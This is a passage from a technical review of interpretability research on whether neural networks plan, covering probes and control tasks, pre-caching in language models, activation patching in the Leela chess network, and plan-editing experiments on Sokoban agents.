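where Fᵏ means applying F k times. Every future action is a function of the present board. An agent's activations must contain a good deal of information about the board or it could not play, so a powerful enough probe could work out the future from them whether or not the agent ever does.

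Even a linear probe can do this in simple cases. Suppose A is an agent in a corridor that goes straight if the next square is free and otherwise turns to whichever side is open.

```
###########
#A........#
#########.#
#########.#
###########
```

The agent will move right eight times and then down twice. To choose each move, it needs only the contents of the squares next to it. Suppose that in all the corridors used to train the probe, the agent starts at the left end and the corridor turns downwards, and that the activations at each square record the walls around that square. A linear probe can then learn that the agent enters a floor square from the left if there is a wall above the square, and from above if there is a wall to its left. The probe will correctly predict the tenth move before the agent makes the first, though nothing in the network represents the tenth move.

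A board-only probe that gets the neighbouring squares would do just as well, which would alert the researcher to the problem. But if the agent can start at either end, a square with walls above and below no longer shows which direction the agent will come from, so the board-only probe can't reliably predict the move there. A convolutional network might spread a signal outwards from the agent, so that the activations at every square record which side the agent is on. A probe could combine this signal with the walls to predict every move and far outperform the board-only probe, even though the agent would still be following the same rule and ignoring the signal.

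Future moves are much harder to predict in Sokoban than in a corridor. A probe with 160 weights could not work out a box's route from the nearby walls, so the DRC network must compute most of the prediction of future pushes. This is stronger evidence of planning than the corridor agent could provide. But the network might make these predictions without using them to choose its moves, so Bush and colleagues also edited the activations along the directions their probes had learned. Researchers later found that some language models contain decodable rhyme information that they don't use.

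### Control tasks

Language researchers had already encountered probes that learn a task themselves instead of reading the answer from a model's activations. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured this problem with a second, meaningless task. Hewitt and Liang's probes labelled each word in a text as one of 45 parts of speech, using activations from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

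| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes perform equally well on the real task, but the larger one can memorise almost anything, so its 97.3% accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe learned 71% of the random labels. This risk of memorisation is one reason to prefer very small probes, such as those of Bush and colleagues.

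*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this control task gives a word the same label in every context, whereas a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. The best way to do the control task is simply to memorise each word's label, which makes it a poor imitation of the real task.

More recent work designs controls around the shortcut that researchers suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether activation patching with a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed. Patching succeeded more often with hidden states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. In one control, the researchers shuffled the labels among hidden states at the same position, so that only position could help a probe predict them. All 50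 probes at the layers they focused on did better than their controls.

An inspector could do the same in Sokoban by shuffling labels among squares with the same surroundings. This would expose the probe in the first version of the corridor example, where squares with the same walls all have the same label, so shuffling changes nothing and the selectivity is zero. In the second version, shuffling would mix up the left and right labels. The control probe would have to guess while the real probe was always correct, so selectivity would be high even though the agent has no plan. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI systems, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. In the corridor, the activations do encode the agent's future moves, but the agent does not use this information.

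### Information stored for later use

A network may use information later without having computed it for that purpose. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) distinguished two explanations for why a language model's hidden states help it with later tokens. In pre-caching, the model computes information because it is likely to help later, even though it is no use for the current token. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the model computes what it needs now, which happens to be useful later too.

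To tell them apart, Wu and colleagues changed the training. A language model normally learns from its prediction errors at every position. Later positions can use activations from earlier ones, so an error at position j also changes how the model computes at an earlier position i. If ℓⱼ is the error at position j and θᵢ stands for the weights as used at position i, ordinary training follows the sum

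Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ

Wu and colleagues' myopic training keeps only the terms with j = i. The model can still read its earlier activations, but training does not optimize them for later use. If this model does much worse than an ordinary one, the ordinary model must benefit from pre-caching.

They first tried this on an artificial task in which preparation helps. The model receives a random number xₙ at each position. Usually it only has to repeat that number, but with probability p it must give the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. A small two-layer network can do this well if it computes sin(10xₙ) as each number arrives and adds up the stored values when it must give the sum.

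The ordinary model learned to do so. With p = 0.3, its error was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for the myopic model and 1.26 for always answering zero. The ordinary model learned to prepare the values even with p = 0.01, where about 90% of them are never needed. Linear probes recovered sin(10xₙ) from the first layer's activations. The probes could not have computed it from xₙ, because it has almost no linear relation to xₙ.

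On ordinary text, preparation mattered much less. Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights. The average error was 3.28 with ordinary training, 3.40 with myopic training, and 5.33 for a version that could not use earlier positions at all. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of context, so most of what GPT-2 carries forward seems to be breadcrumbs. The gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with size in a family of models with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights. Even the largest of these is small by current standards, so the GPT-2 result is a poor guide to today's largest models. In a multiplication task, Wu and colleagues also found signs that pre-caching lets models compute on filler tokens.

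Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, added a third explanation, which they call circuit sharing. A language model uses the same weights at every position, so a computation it learns because it is useful at one position may also run at others where it is not. They studied a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network represents even squares that have no effect on the next legal moves, and both pre-caching and circuit sharing contributed to those representations during training. The DRC agent reuses its weights across squares and ticks, so some of its decoded arrows might have a similar origin.

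How far ahead a model carries information also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much a model's computation before its first output token revealed about later tokens. This information mostly concerned the next few tokens when the models generated strings from an artificial grammar, but it covered the later tokens much more evenly when they had to find a path. The same system could therefore appear to plan further ahead on some tests than on others.

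Pre-caching is closer to planning than breadcrumbs are, but sin(10xₙ) is not an action, and the model stores it without comparing alternatives. The method is also awkward for an inspector, who would have to retrain the system with the developer's data. Even then, a small gap would show only that a system could do nearly as well without pre-caching, and the developer's system might still use it.

### Comparing planning and non-planning agents

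If decodable actions were a good sign of planning, they should be easier to decode from agents that plan. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared three kinds of agent. MuZero and Thinker plan explicitly, using a model of the game and a built-in planning procedure. Chung and colleagues classed the DRC agent as planning implicitly and IMPALA as not planning. They trained predictors of each agent's future actions, with and without access to the agent's inner state, and compared the results. The inner state was the plan itself for explicit planners and the activations for the other agents.

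The explicit planners' plans were much more useful for prediction than the other agents' activations. Access to activations improved prediction only moderately for both DRC and IMPALA. The test therefore distinguished agents with a readable, built-in plan from the others, but did not clearly distinguish DRC, the supposed implicit planner, from IMPALA, the supposed non-planner. An inspector needs the second distinction, because a built-in planner is already visible in the source code.

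The similar results for DRC and IMPALA have at least two possible explanations. The DRC agent's activations may contain a plan that the predictor failed to extract. The later probes of Bush and colleagues make this plausible, since they tested for particular information at particular squares instead of relying on a predictor to extract it. Or IMPALA may also do some planning. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a ResNet agent, so we can't assume that an agent without a built-in planner doesn't plan.

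Chung and colleagues also predicted actions by running the agent forward in a learned simulation of its environment, without reading the agent's inner state. This can work for any agent whose behaviour is regular enough, including one that moves down a corridor by following a fixed rule.

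## 2024: disturbing a chess network's record of a future move

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues used both probes and interventions to look for signs of future moves in Leela Chess Zero, a freely available chess engine.

Leela normally combines a neural network with a hand-written tree search. Jenner and colleagues left out the search and studied the policy network, which takes a position and gives a probability for every legal move. It is a feed-forward network, so a tester cannot give it thinking steps, and any look-ahead has to happen within a single pass. It still plays well. A slightly smaller version without search reached a rating of over 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far above most amateurs but below the best players.

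The network learned to predict the choices of an earlier Leela that used search. Like the copying network that Guez and colleagues discussed, it might therefore play well without looking ahead itself.

The network is a transformer, the type behind most language models, with 15 layers and 109 million weights. It keeps a separate list of 768 activations for each of the 64 squares. At the end, it scores each move from the activations at two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might store future moves the same way, in the activations at the squares involved.

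### Puzzles and corrupted positions

They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles. Each has a single winning move and a recorded best line for both sides. They counted each side's moves separately, so the solver's first move, the opponent's reply and the solver's next move are moves one, two and three. A puzzle had to meet these conditions:

- A much weaker network, with 390,000 weights, gave at most 10% probability to each of the solver's moves.
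- Leela gave at least 50% to each of them.
- The weak network gave at least 50% to the opponent's reply, so the line was close to forced.

About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5%. The first condition removes puzzles that simple heuristics can solve. The second removes puzzles that the network gets wrong, since it may not represent their solutions at all.

Activation patching also needs a second, "corrupted" position that differs from the first in one important detail. For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues generated candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece to an empty square. They kept those that cut Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10% but hardly lowered the weak network's. They dropped candidates that made the position much better for the solver, since these often just created a more attractive move elsewhere. From the rest, they chose the one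 that changed the weak network's move probabilities least. The change therefore matters for a reason the weak network does not detect.

### One puzzle, square by square

In one puzzle, white moves a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and white then moves a rook from d4 to h4, which is checkmate. Giving up the knight makes sense only because of the rook move. The corrupted position differs on h6, which makes the knight move a bad choice.

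The test works as follows:

1. Run the network on the corrupted position and record its activations.
2. Run it on the original position, but at one layer replace the activations of one square with the recorded ones.
3. Let the remaining layers run, and see how much the probability of the knight move has fallen.

Jenner and colleagues repeated this for every square and layer. In early layers, h6 had the largest effect, because the two positions differ there. In late layers it was g6, whose activations the network uses to score the knight move. But in the middle layers it was h4, where the rook would land two moves later. The square h4 is the same in both positions, so its activations can differ only because earlier layers have brought in information from h6.

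They measured each effect as a fall in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the winning move. Across all puzzles, patching the third move's landing square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would take a probability of 50% down to 13%. For a demanding comparison, they took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the corrupted square and the landing squares of the first and third moves. These largest effects averaged 0.55, which would take 50% down to about 37%.

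Disturbing the network's record of the opponent's reply had no similar effect in puzzles where that reply landed on a different square from the other moves. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to matter.

### From the third move back to the first

If the rook move to h4 is a reason to play the knight to g6, information has to get from h4 to g6. In a transformer, attention heads move this information. Each head computes a weight for every pair of squares, which sets how much information one square takes from the other. Leela has 24 heads in each layer.

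One attention head, head 12 in layer 12, had by far the largest effect when Jenner and colleagues patched the heads one at a time. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 weights was the one that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting this weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting all the other 4,095 to zero had a much smaller effect. In most puzzles, though, removing the single weight lowered the log odds by less than 1.5, so it cannot be the only route for this information.

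Other heads have weights that follow how a particular piece moves. Jenner and colleagues found 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. They suspected that the network uses these heads to work out what a piece could do after a future move. To test this, they took puzzles with lines longer than three moves and stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the third move's landing square. They left the connection to the piece's starting square intact so the network could still represent the move. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces or blocking a random square made little difference.

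They also trained a probe to find the third move's landing square. It takes the activations hₜ at the first move's landing square and compares them with the activations h_y at every square y:

P(y) ∝ exp((U h_y) · (V hₜ))

U and V are learned tables of weights. After layer 12, the probe picked the right square 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a copy of Leela with random weights. The probe's accuracy therefore comes at least partly from what Leela learned in training. But the random copy contains no chess knowledge at all, so this comparison does not rule out that the probe relies on more ordinary chess knowledge, such as which squares are weakly defended.

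### How the choice of puzzles affects the result

The filters changed the mix of puzzles. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection, the first two moves land on the same square, usually because the solver sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. The weak network may do especially badly on sacrifices, so the filters would keep more of them.

Nearly all the effects were weaker in the other 17% of puzzles. In those puzzles, the single weight in head 12 mattered less than the head's other weights combined. The averages therefore mostly describe how Leela handles sacrifices. They would probably be smaller on a more typical set of puzzles, and might be smaller still in ordinary positions. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela always looks ahead.

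A tester who wants to show that a network sometimes looks ahead can reasonably accept this bias and choose positions where look-ahead is most useful. Showing that a network does not look ahead is harder, because a weak result might only mean that the test positions did not call for it. The method also requires knowing the best line in advance, which is easy in chess but much harder in most tasks that developers train AI systems for.

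Cruz (2025), *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, sorted the puzzles by which moves share a landing square and found large differences between the groups. Patching the fifth move's landing square had a strong effect when the opponent had just captured the piece that made the third move, but almost none when the fifth move was a recapture. Head 12 was most important in lines that ended in checkmate, while another head in the same layer was more active in lines that did not. When all three moves landed on different squares, no single head had much effect.

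The network's look-ahead is also weaker for moves further in the future. Cruz found a small effect for the seventh move, the solver's fourth, but a probe for that move did only slightly better than one trained on a random network.

### Two lines at once

Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line in each puzzle. They did not test whether Leela compares that line with others, which is necessary for it to count as searching. Cruz looked for positions in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and predicted with high confidence how each line would continue. Only 609 of about 4 million puzzles met all his conditions.

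Patching the landing square of the third move in one line often raised the probability of the first move in the other. The network therefore seems to represent a later move in both lines. But its probabilities must add up to 100%, so lowering the probability of one of two leading moves tends to raise the other's. The result shows that representing a later move in a line makes the network favor that line's first move, but not that the network compares where the two lines lead. The groups of puzzles were also small, with between 36 and 111 in each.

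Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied a newer Leela network, BT4. They broke its computation into features, components that are active only on certain squares in certain positions and often have a recognisable meaning. For each of the network's top two moves, they found the 100 features that influenced it most. On average, the two sets shared only about 7% of their combined features. The overlap was under 2% when the network strongly favoured one move.

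This suggests the network assesses candidate moves side by side. Some of the separation probably comes from the design, because the network reads the scores of different moves from different squares. The overlap rose to 13.7% when both moves began on the same square. Separate features also need not involve future moves, since a network could rate two captures separately using only the current board.

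### Solutions lost in the last layers

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, repeated the tests on puzzles that Leela gets wrong. They read off a provisional move after each layer by switching off the contributions of all later layers. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, the right move ranked first after some layer but not after the last one.

Leela still showed signs of look-ahead. The third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect in the middle layers, and a probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Yet in 68.3% of these puzzles, Leela chose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers biased the network towards safe play. When they steered the activations in layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

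Leela has a second output that estimates the chances of winning from a given position. Sandmann and colleagues used it to compare the positions after the right move and after the move Leela chose, and it favoured the right move in 97% of the puzzles. Comparing the outcomes one move ahead would therefore have corrected nearly all of these mistakes, but the policy network did not do this reliably in a single pass. If it does search, later layers can override the result. A tester who looked only at the final moves would count these puzzles as failures and miss the look-ahead inside the network.

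### Look-ahead or pattern recognition

A strong chess player might recognise the knight sacrifice and rook checkmate as a familiar pattern, without working through the moves. Leela could have learned thousands of such patterns. The weak network has about 1/280 as many weights as Leela, so it screens out only the patterns simple enough for a network of that size.

The patching result does not rule out this explanation. A pattern for this sacrifice might include the fact that a rook can reach h4 safely, and the network might store that fact at h4. Replacing the activations there would then disrupt the pattern and make the knight move less likely, as disrupting a plan would.

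Lin and colleagues give an example of how much a move's probability can depend on such facts about the current position. White could checkmate at once by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, but BT4 gave this move a probability of only 28.8%. One feature marks squares that an enemy rook defends. When Lin and colleagues copied its activation to h7, which the rook did not defend, the move's probability fell to 9.3%. When they instead removed a feature that registers white's own pawn on g2, which seems unrelated to the checkmate, the probability rose to 90.6%.

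The experiment with the piece-movement heads is harder to explain by patterns, because the effect depended on which piece would arrive on the square and on information about what that piece could do from there. A collection of patterns could reproduce this only if it covered many pieces, squares and continuations. Cruz also found that head 12 responds to similar sequences whether they begin at the first, third or fifth move, which suggests a general mechanism, but he could not determine whether the network was planning or using sophisticated pattern matching.

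The patching experiments also do not show a causally used plan. They show only that damaging the information about a future move makes the right first move less likely. A stronger test would insert a different third move and check whether the network then chose a first move that prepared for it. Even a successful edit could change only Leela's present move, because the network starts afresh in every position, so the tester could not see whether it went on to carry out the edited plan.

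## 2025: editing the plan of a Sokoban agent

Jenner and colleagues disturbed a chess network's record of a future move but did not replace it with another move. The DRC agent allows a stronger test. Its memory carries over from one move to the next, so a tester can write a different plan into its activations and see whether the agent follows it over a whole game.

Bush and colleagues did this with the vectors that their probes had learned. To make the network represent label k at a square, they added the label's vector wₖ to the activations g at that square:

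g′ = g + wₖ

This raises the probe's score for label k by wₖ · wₖ, the squared length of the vector.

### Making the agent take the long way round

Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. In "Agent-Shortcut" levels, the agent can reach the boxes by either route. In "Box-Shortcut" levels, three boxes are already next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth to its target by either route. Without an edit, the agent chooses the short route. The diagram shows a simplified Agent-Shortcut position with only one box.

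```
##########
#Axxx....#
#v###....#
#.###.BT.#
#........#
##########
```

The agent can solve this level in seven moves by going along the top or in nine by going round the bottom. At the squares marked x, the tester adds the vector for "never", meaning that the agent will not enter them. At the square marked v, the tester adds the vector for the direction in which the agent would enter it on the long route. Bush and colleagues added the "never" vector at every step of the game, but added the direction vector only until the agent entered the marked square or, in Box-Shortcut levels, pushed the box off its starting square.

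They designed 25 levels of each type by hand and made eight versions of each by rotating and reflecting it, which gave 200 levels per type. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the edits with vectors from untrained, random probes, scaled to a similar length. The table shows average success rates over five trained and five random probes.

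| Layer edited | Agent route, trained | Agent route, random | Box route, trained | Box route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random probes did surprisingly well, but their results varied widely. For agent routes at layer 3, they averaged 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9 points, so at least one of the five must have worked on most of the levels. The design of the levels probably explains this. Each level has only two sensible routes, and the edit disturbs the short one at every step, so any vector that happens to steer the agent away from those squares will make it take the long one. The trained vectors did better at every layer and much more consistently, but the gap is modest for box routes at layer 1. The 200 levels also include only 25 designs, so the sample is less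 varied than its size suggests.

Much of the edit's success came from closing the short route. When Bush and colleagues left out the "never" vectors and added only the direction, success fell, much further for agent routes than for box routes. They suggest that the network plans the agent's path largely by avoiding certain squares. The strength of the edit also mattered, since weak edits changed little and very strong ones pushed the activations outside their normal range and failed.

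The plans decoded after an edit are better evidence that the agent was following a plan than the success rates are. Bush and colleagues wrote into the network only the first step of the long route. In their examples, probes applied four steps into the game also decoded the rest of that route, so the network had filled in the steps that the researchers left out.

### Changing a later step to fix the first move

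These edits make the agent play worse. Bush and colleagues also tried to make it play better, using 200 Cutoff levels, again based on 25 designs. In these levels, pushing the near box straight onto its target blocks a corridor. The agent solved none when it had to move at once, but the vast majority after enough thinking steps. In a similar set of levels, the number of thinking steps it needed to solve at least half rose from zero with a two-square corridor to three with a 14-square corridor.

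One edit changed the planned push to move the near box out of the way. Another left the box alone and changed the agent's later path. It added a vector at the target square in the corridor mouth, representing the agent walking through that square into the corridor. With a suitable layer and strength, either edit let the agent solve levels it otherwise failed. At layer 2, the path edit was highly successful, while the box edit did no better than random vectors. At layer 3, the box edit worked much better than the path edit.

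Editing the agent's path comes close to the test that was missing in chess. The tester inserts a later step, and the agent changes its first push to make room for it. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between parts of its plan at or just after layer 2. A heuristic could still explain the change. If the added vector resembles a signal that the corridor is in use, a learned rule against blocking such corridors would produce the same push.

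### A more exact edit on harder levels

Adding a fixed vector raises a label's score by the same amount whether the score was already high or very low. It can also change the scores of other labels. Taufeeque and colleagues used an edit that makes the smallest change needed to bring the score up to a chosen value α:

h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) max(0, α − h · p)

Here h is the list of activations, p is the probe's vector for the chosen label, and ‖p‖² is the squared length of p. Suppose there are only two activations, with h = (1, 0), p = (3, 4) and α = 30. The score is h · p = 3, which is 27 short of the target, and ‖p‖² = 25. The edit therefore adds 27/25 = 1.08 times p:

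h′ = (1, 0) + 1.08 × (3, 4) = (4.24, 4.32)

The new score is 3 × 4.24 + 4 × 4.32 = 30, as intended. Adding p itself would have given (4, 4) and a score of 28. If the score had already been 50, the exact edit would have left it unchanged, but adding p would have raised it to 75. For probes with several direction labels, Taufeeque and colleagues also set the scores of the other labels to zero.

They tested the edit on hard benchmark levels, step by step, and counted how often the agent's action changed as intended. The average covers 24,000 data points. The best-case measure covers 8,000 and counts an edit as successful if at least one of the three alternative directions works without leaving a box obviously stuck. They searched for the best α for each probe.

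| What the edit changes | α | Average | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of a box | 30 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 10 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box moves next | 40 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target the agent fills next | 30 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

Taufeeque and colleagues introduced the best-case measure because the network seemed to avoid pushes that would get a box stuck. But the higher figures are not evidence of this, because at least one of three tries is more likely to succeed than a single try. If each try had an independent 49.3% chance, at least one would succeed in 1 − 0.507³ = 87% of cases, slightly more than the 82.5% they measured. The same calculation gives 20% for agent directions, where they measured 20.7%.

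The next-box and next-target edits had little effect, even though probes can partly decode both from the activations. The network may not use that information, or it may use it in a form that these vectors don't match. Imperfect vectors may also explain some of the failed direction edits, since later work on the same agent had more success editing individual channels, the separate numbers that the network keeps for each square.

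### Why edits to the agent's route gave such different results

Edits to the agent's route succeeded at least 90% of the time in one study and 7.1% of the time in the other, but the two tests required different things.

| | Bush and colleagues | Taufeeque and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Handmade, with two clear routes | Hard benchmark levels |
| Squares edited | The whole short route and the start of the long one | The current square of the agent or box |
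| Duration | Up to the whole game | Measured one step at a time |
| Success | Solving the level by the long route | Changing the action as intended |

In an Agent-Shortcut level, both routes lead to the same boxes, so taking the long one adds a few steps without disrupting the rest of the plan. In a hard level, the planned pushes largely determine where the agent must go, because it has to stand on the correct side of each box. An edit that sends it elsewhere for one step conflicts with what the network still represents about the boxes. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that the network relies mainly on the boxes' directions and uses the agent's directions secondarily. This would also explain why box edits worked better than agent edits in their study but worse in the other study.

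The remaining differences also favour the handmade levels. Bush and colleagues blocked the alternative route throughout the game, and removing that part of the edit reduced success most for agent routes. Random vectors alone sent the agent the long way in about 30% of attempts. The agents also differed, as Taufeeque and colleagues trained theirs for about eight times as long. Neither success rate is a fixed property of DRC agents, so a pass mark based on one design would be meaningless for the other.

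The box results are closer together, at 56.2% to 80.6% in one study and 49.3% in the other. The 49.3% figure is better evidence that the DRC agent uses a represented plan in ordinary difficult play, because it comes from single-square edits on levels that were not designed for the test.

### Refusing bad plans

On the hard levels, the network resisted some edits that would have made a level unsolvable. For example, it avoided pushing a box against a wall if the box would later have to leave it to reach its target. It also usually dropped a poor plan once the editing stopped. In one nearly empty level, Taufeeque and colleagues wrote a roundabout route for a box into the network during the first four steps. The agent followed it for those steps, then switched to a shorter one.

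Both kinds of behaviour count as failures under the definition of a causally used plan, because the agent does not follow the altered plan. But an agent that evaluates consequences should refuse a push that ruins the level and abandon a detour when nothing keeps it on that route, so a better planner could get a lower score on this test.

But resistance does not require planning, since a learned rule against pushing boxes into walls would produce some of it. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest another explanation. They edited only the current square, so the activations at other squares still described the old plan, and this conflict may have made the network malfunction. The old plan could also have spread back from those squares once the edit stopped, without any new evaluation.

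Another handmade level had two equally good paths. Without an edit, the agent took three steps to the right, came back and went left. When Taufeeque and colleagues wrote either path into the network on the first step only, the agent followed that path to the end. After three steps to the right, the board was the same with and without the edit, but the unedited agent turned back and the edited one continued. A rule based only on the current board cannot explain this difference, so the agent was acting on something in its memory.

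In these examples, the edited plan lasted when it was as good as the alternative and disappeared when it was worse. This is some evidence that the agent evaluates the plan rather than simply being confused by the edit, but a few toy levels are not conclusive. A better test would write a complete and consistent plan across the whole board, then compare harmless detours with routes that get a box stuck. If the agent accepted the detours but still refused the routes that get a box stuck, leftovers of the old plan could not explain the refusal. Until someone runs this test, an inspector should not treat resistance to an edit as a sign that the agent has no plan.

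### Agents without recurrence, and another game

Both studies also looked for plans in ResNets, feed-forward agents that cannot take extra thinking steps. Bush and colleagues trained one with 24 blocks of layers. Probes for box directions became more accurate up to about the tenth block, and probes for agent directions up to about the sixteenth. This order suggests the network first computes where the boxes should go and then how the agent should move. In two of four example levels, the plan decoded from the first ten blocks became a complete solution.

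Bush and colleagues then edited the ResNet's activations with the same method, using vectors four times as strong as in the main experiment. Edits at the first block were very successful for both agent and box routes, even though probes decoded the plan more accurately later in the network. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network makes an initial plan there and then refines it. But activations this early may mostly describe the board. A strong edit could have made the short route look blocked, and an agent with no plan might also go round an obstacle. As with Leela, a successful edit cannot show that the network keeps to a plan over time.

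A probe that used all nine blocks of Taufeeque and colleagues' ResNet predicted box directions with an F1 score of 84.5%, close to the 86.4% for DRC(3,3). The best single-block probe scored 63.9%, which suggests that different blocks hold different parts of the plan. The decoded plan did not improve as the game went on, which is expected because the network starts afresh at every move. The paper's introduction describes this plan as causal, but the appendix supports that claim only with probes, not edits.

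Bush and colleagues also trained a DRC(3,3) agent on Mini PacMan. The agent moves through a maze of 13 by 13 squares, eating food while ghosts chase it. If it eats a power pill, it can eat the ghosts for the next 20 turns. Using the agent-direction labels from Sokoban, they found little evidence of a plan. After trying other labels, they could decode which squares the agent would visit within the next 16 steps. The decoded paths often led towards a pill or an edible ghost, and large parts of them changed during play.

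This evidence is preliminary. Bush and colleagues chose the labels after other labels had failed, got fairly low scores, and did not edit the paths. The earlier failure matters most for an inspector, because one who had tried only the Sokoban labels might have concluded that the agent had no plan, when the labels may have been wrong for the game.

### Using a plan without comparing plans

An agent that only repairs a single route could pass these tests as well as one that searches. If a tester marks the short route as "never", the repairing agent replaces the broken part of its route and the searching agent chooses the next best route, so both go the long way round. In the Cutoff levels, too, the agent might adjust a single plan until its parts fit together.

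Showing that the agent compares routes would require a different edit. The tester would have to find where the network stores its estimate of how good each route is, then raise the estimate for the worse route without changing either route. If the agent then switched, its choice would depend on the estimates. When Taufeeque and colleagues looked for such estimates, a probe with access to the whole board accounted for at least 97.7% of the variation in the agent's overall forecast of reward. Probes for single squares accounted for 41% to 79.2%, and the researchers saw no sign that these probes were decoding the values of different plans. The overall forecast may depend mostly on how many squares the agent still has to cross, which a network with a single plan could also estimate.

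### Edits that work through an unused pathway

An edit can even change behaviour in the intended way without changing the information that the network normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed this with a tiny network that copies its input x to its output. It has three internal units with activations (x, 0, x), and its output is

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

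Only h₃ both varies with the input and affects the output. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero, although it could affect the output if it weren't.

Suppose the input is 1, so the activations are (1, 0, 1), and a researcher patches in information from a run with input 5, where they are (5, 0, 5). The researcher copies only the part along the direction (1, 1, 0), which combines the first two units. The activations become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5, although h₃ is still 1. The patch used the variation in the first unit to switch on the second, which the network never uses in normal operation.

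Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. The model completes sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and part of its method depends on which name came first. They trained a direction in one layer so that patching along it would reverse this information. The patch reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but replacing all the activations in that layer increased the preference by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that could not affect the output, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. At another location in the model, where they believed the information was, the same removal lowered the reduction only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

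Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute that these cases are illusions. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, they argue that sensible explanations would also count as illusions under the definition, and that the practical examples result from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. An illusion is difficult to define even in the tiny network because, as Makelov and colleagues themselves note, describing its three units in different coordinates can make the "illusory" direction look like the genuine one.

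Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, examined a related puzzle, how patching part of a network's state can have a larger effect than patching all of it. They proved that the effects of patching parts at right angles to one another add up approximately to the effect of patching the whole. In the tiny network, patching along (1, 1, 0) raises the output by 4, patching along (1, −1, 0) lowers it by 4, and patching h₃ raises it by 4. The total is 4, the same as for the whole state. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. In their language-model experiments, most of the excess disappeared when they trained the direction to match the effect of switching the whole input rather than to have as large an effect as possible.

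This problem is less likely to affect the Sokoban edits because Bush and colleagues and Taufeeque and colleagues trained their probes to predict future moves, not to change them. They adjusted the strength of some edits to get better results, but this gave them much less control over the outcome than choosing the direction would have. A probe's vector could still combine a signal that the network doesn't use with a pathway that is normally inactive. This is less likely because the decoded plans extend beyond the edited squares, which suggests that the network's usual process for building a route incorporated the change.

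A direct check would be to record a game in which the agent chose the long route by itself, perhaps because a wall blocked the short one, and copy its activations at the relevant squares into a game where both routes are open. If the copied activations had little effect but the probe's vector sent the agent the long way, the vector would probably be working through a pathway that the agent doesn't normally use to plan.

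## 2025 to 2026: checking the tests against the Sokoban network's mechanism

The best way to check a test is to try it on a system whose workings researchers already understand, and the DRC agent now comes close to being one. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues worked out much of the agent's algorithm from its weights. *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) presents the same analysis. The group had probed and edited the same network in 2024, so they could compare those results directly with the mechanism.

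### How the network builds a route

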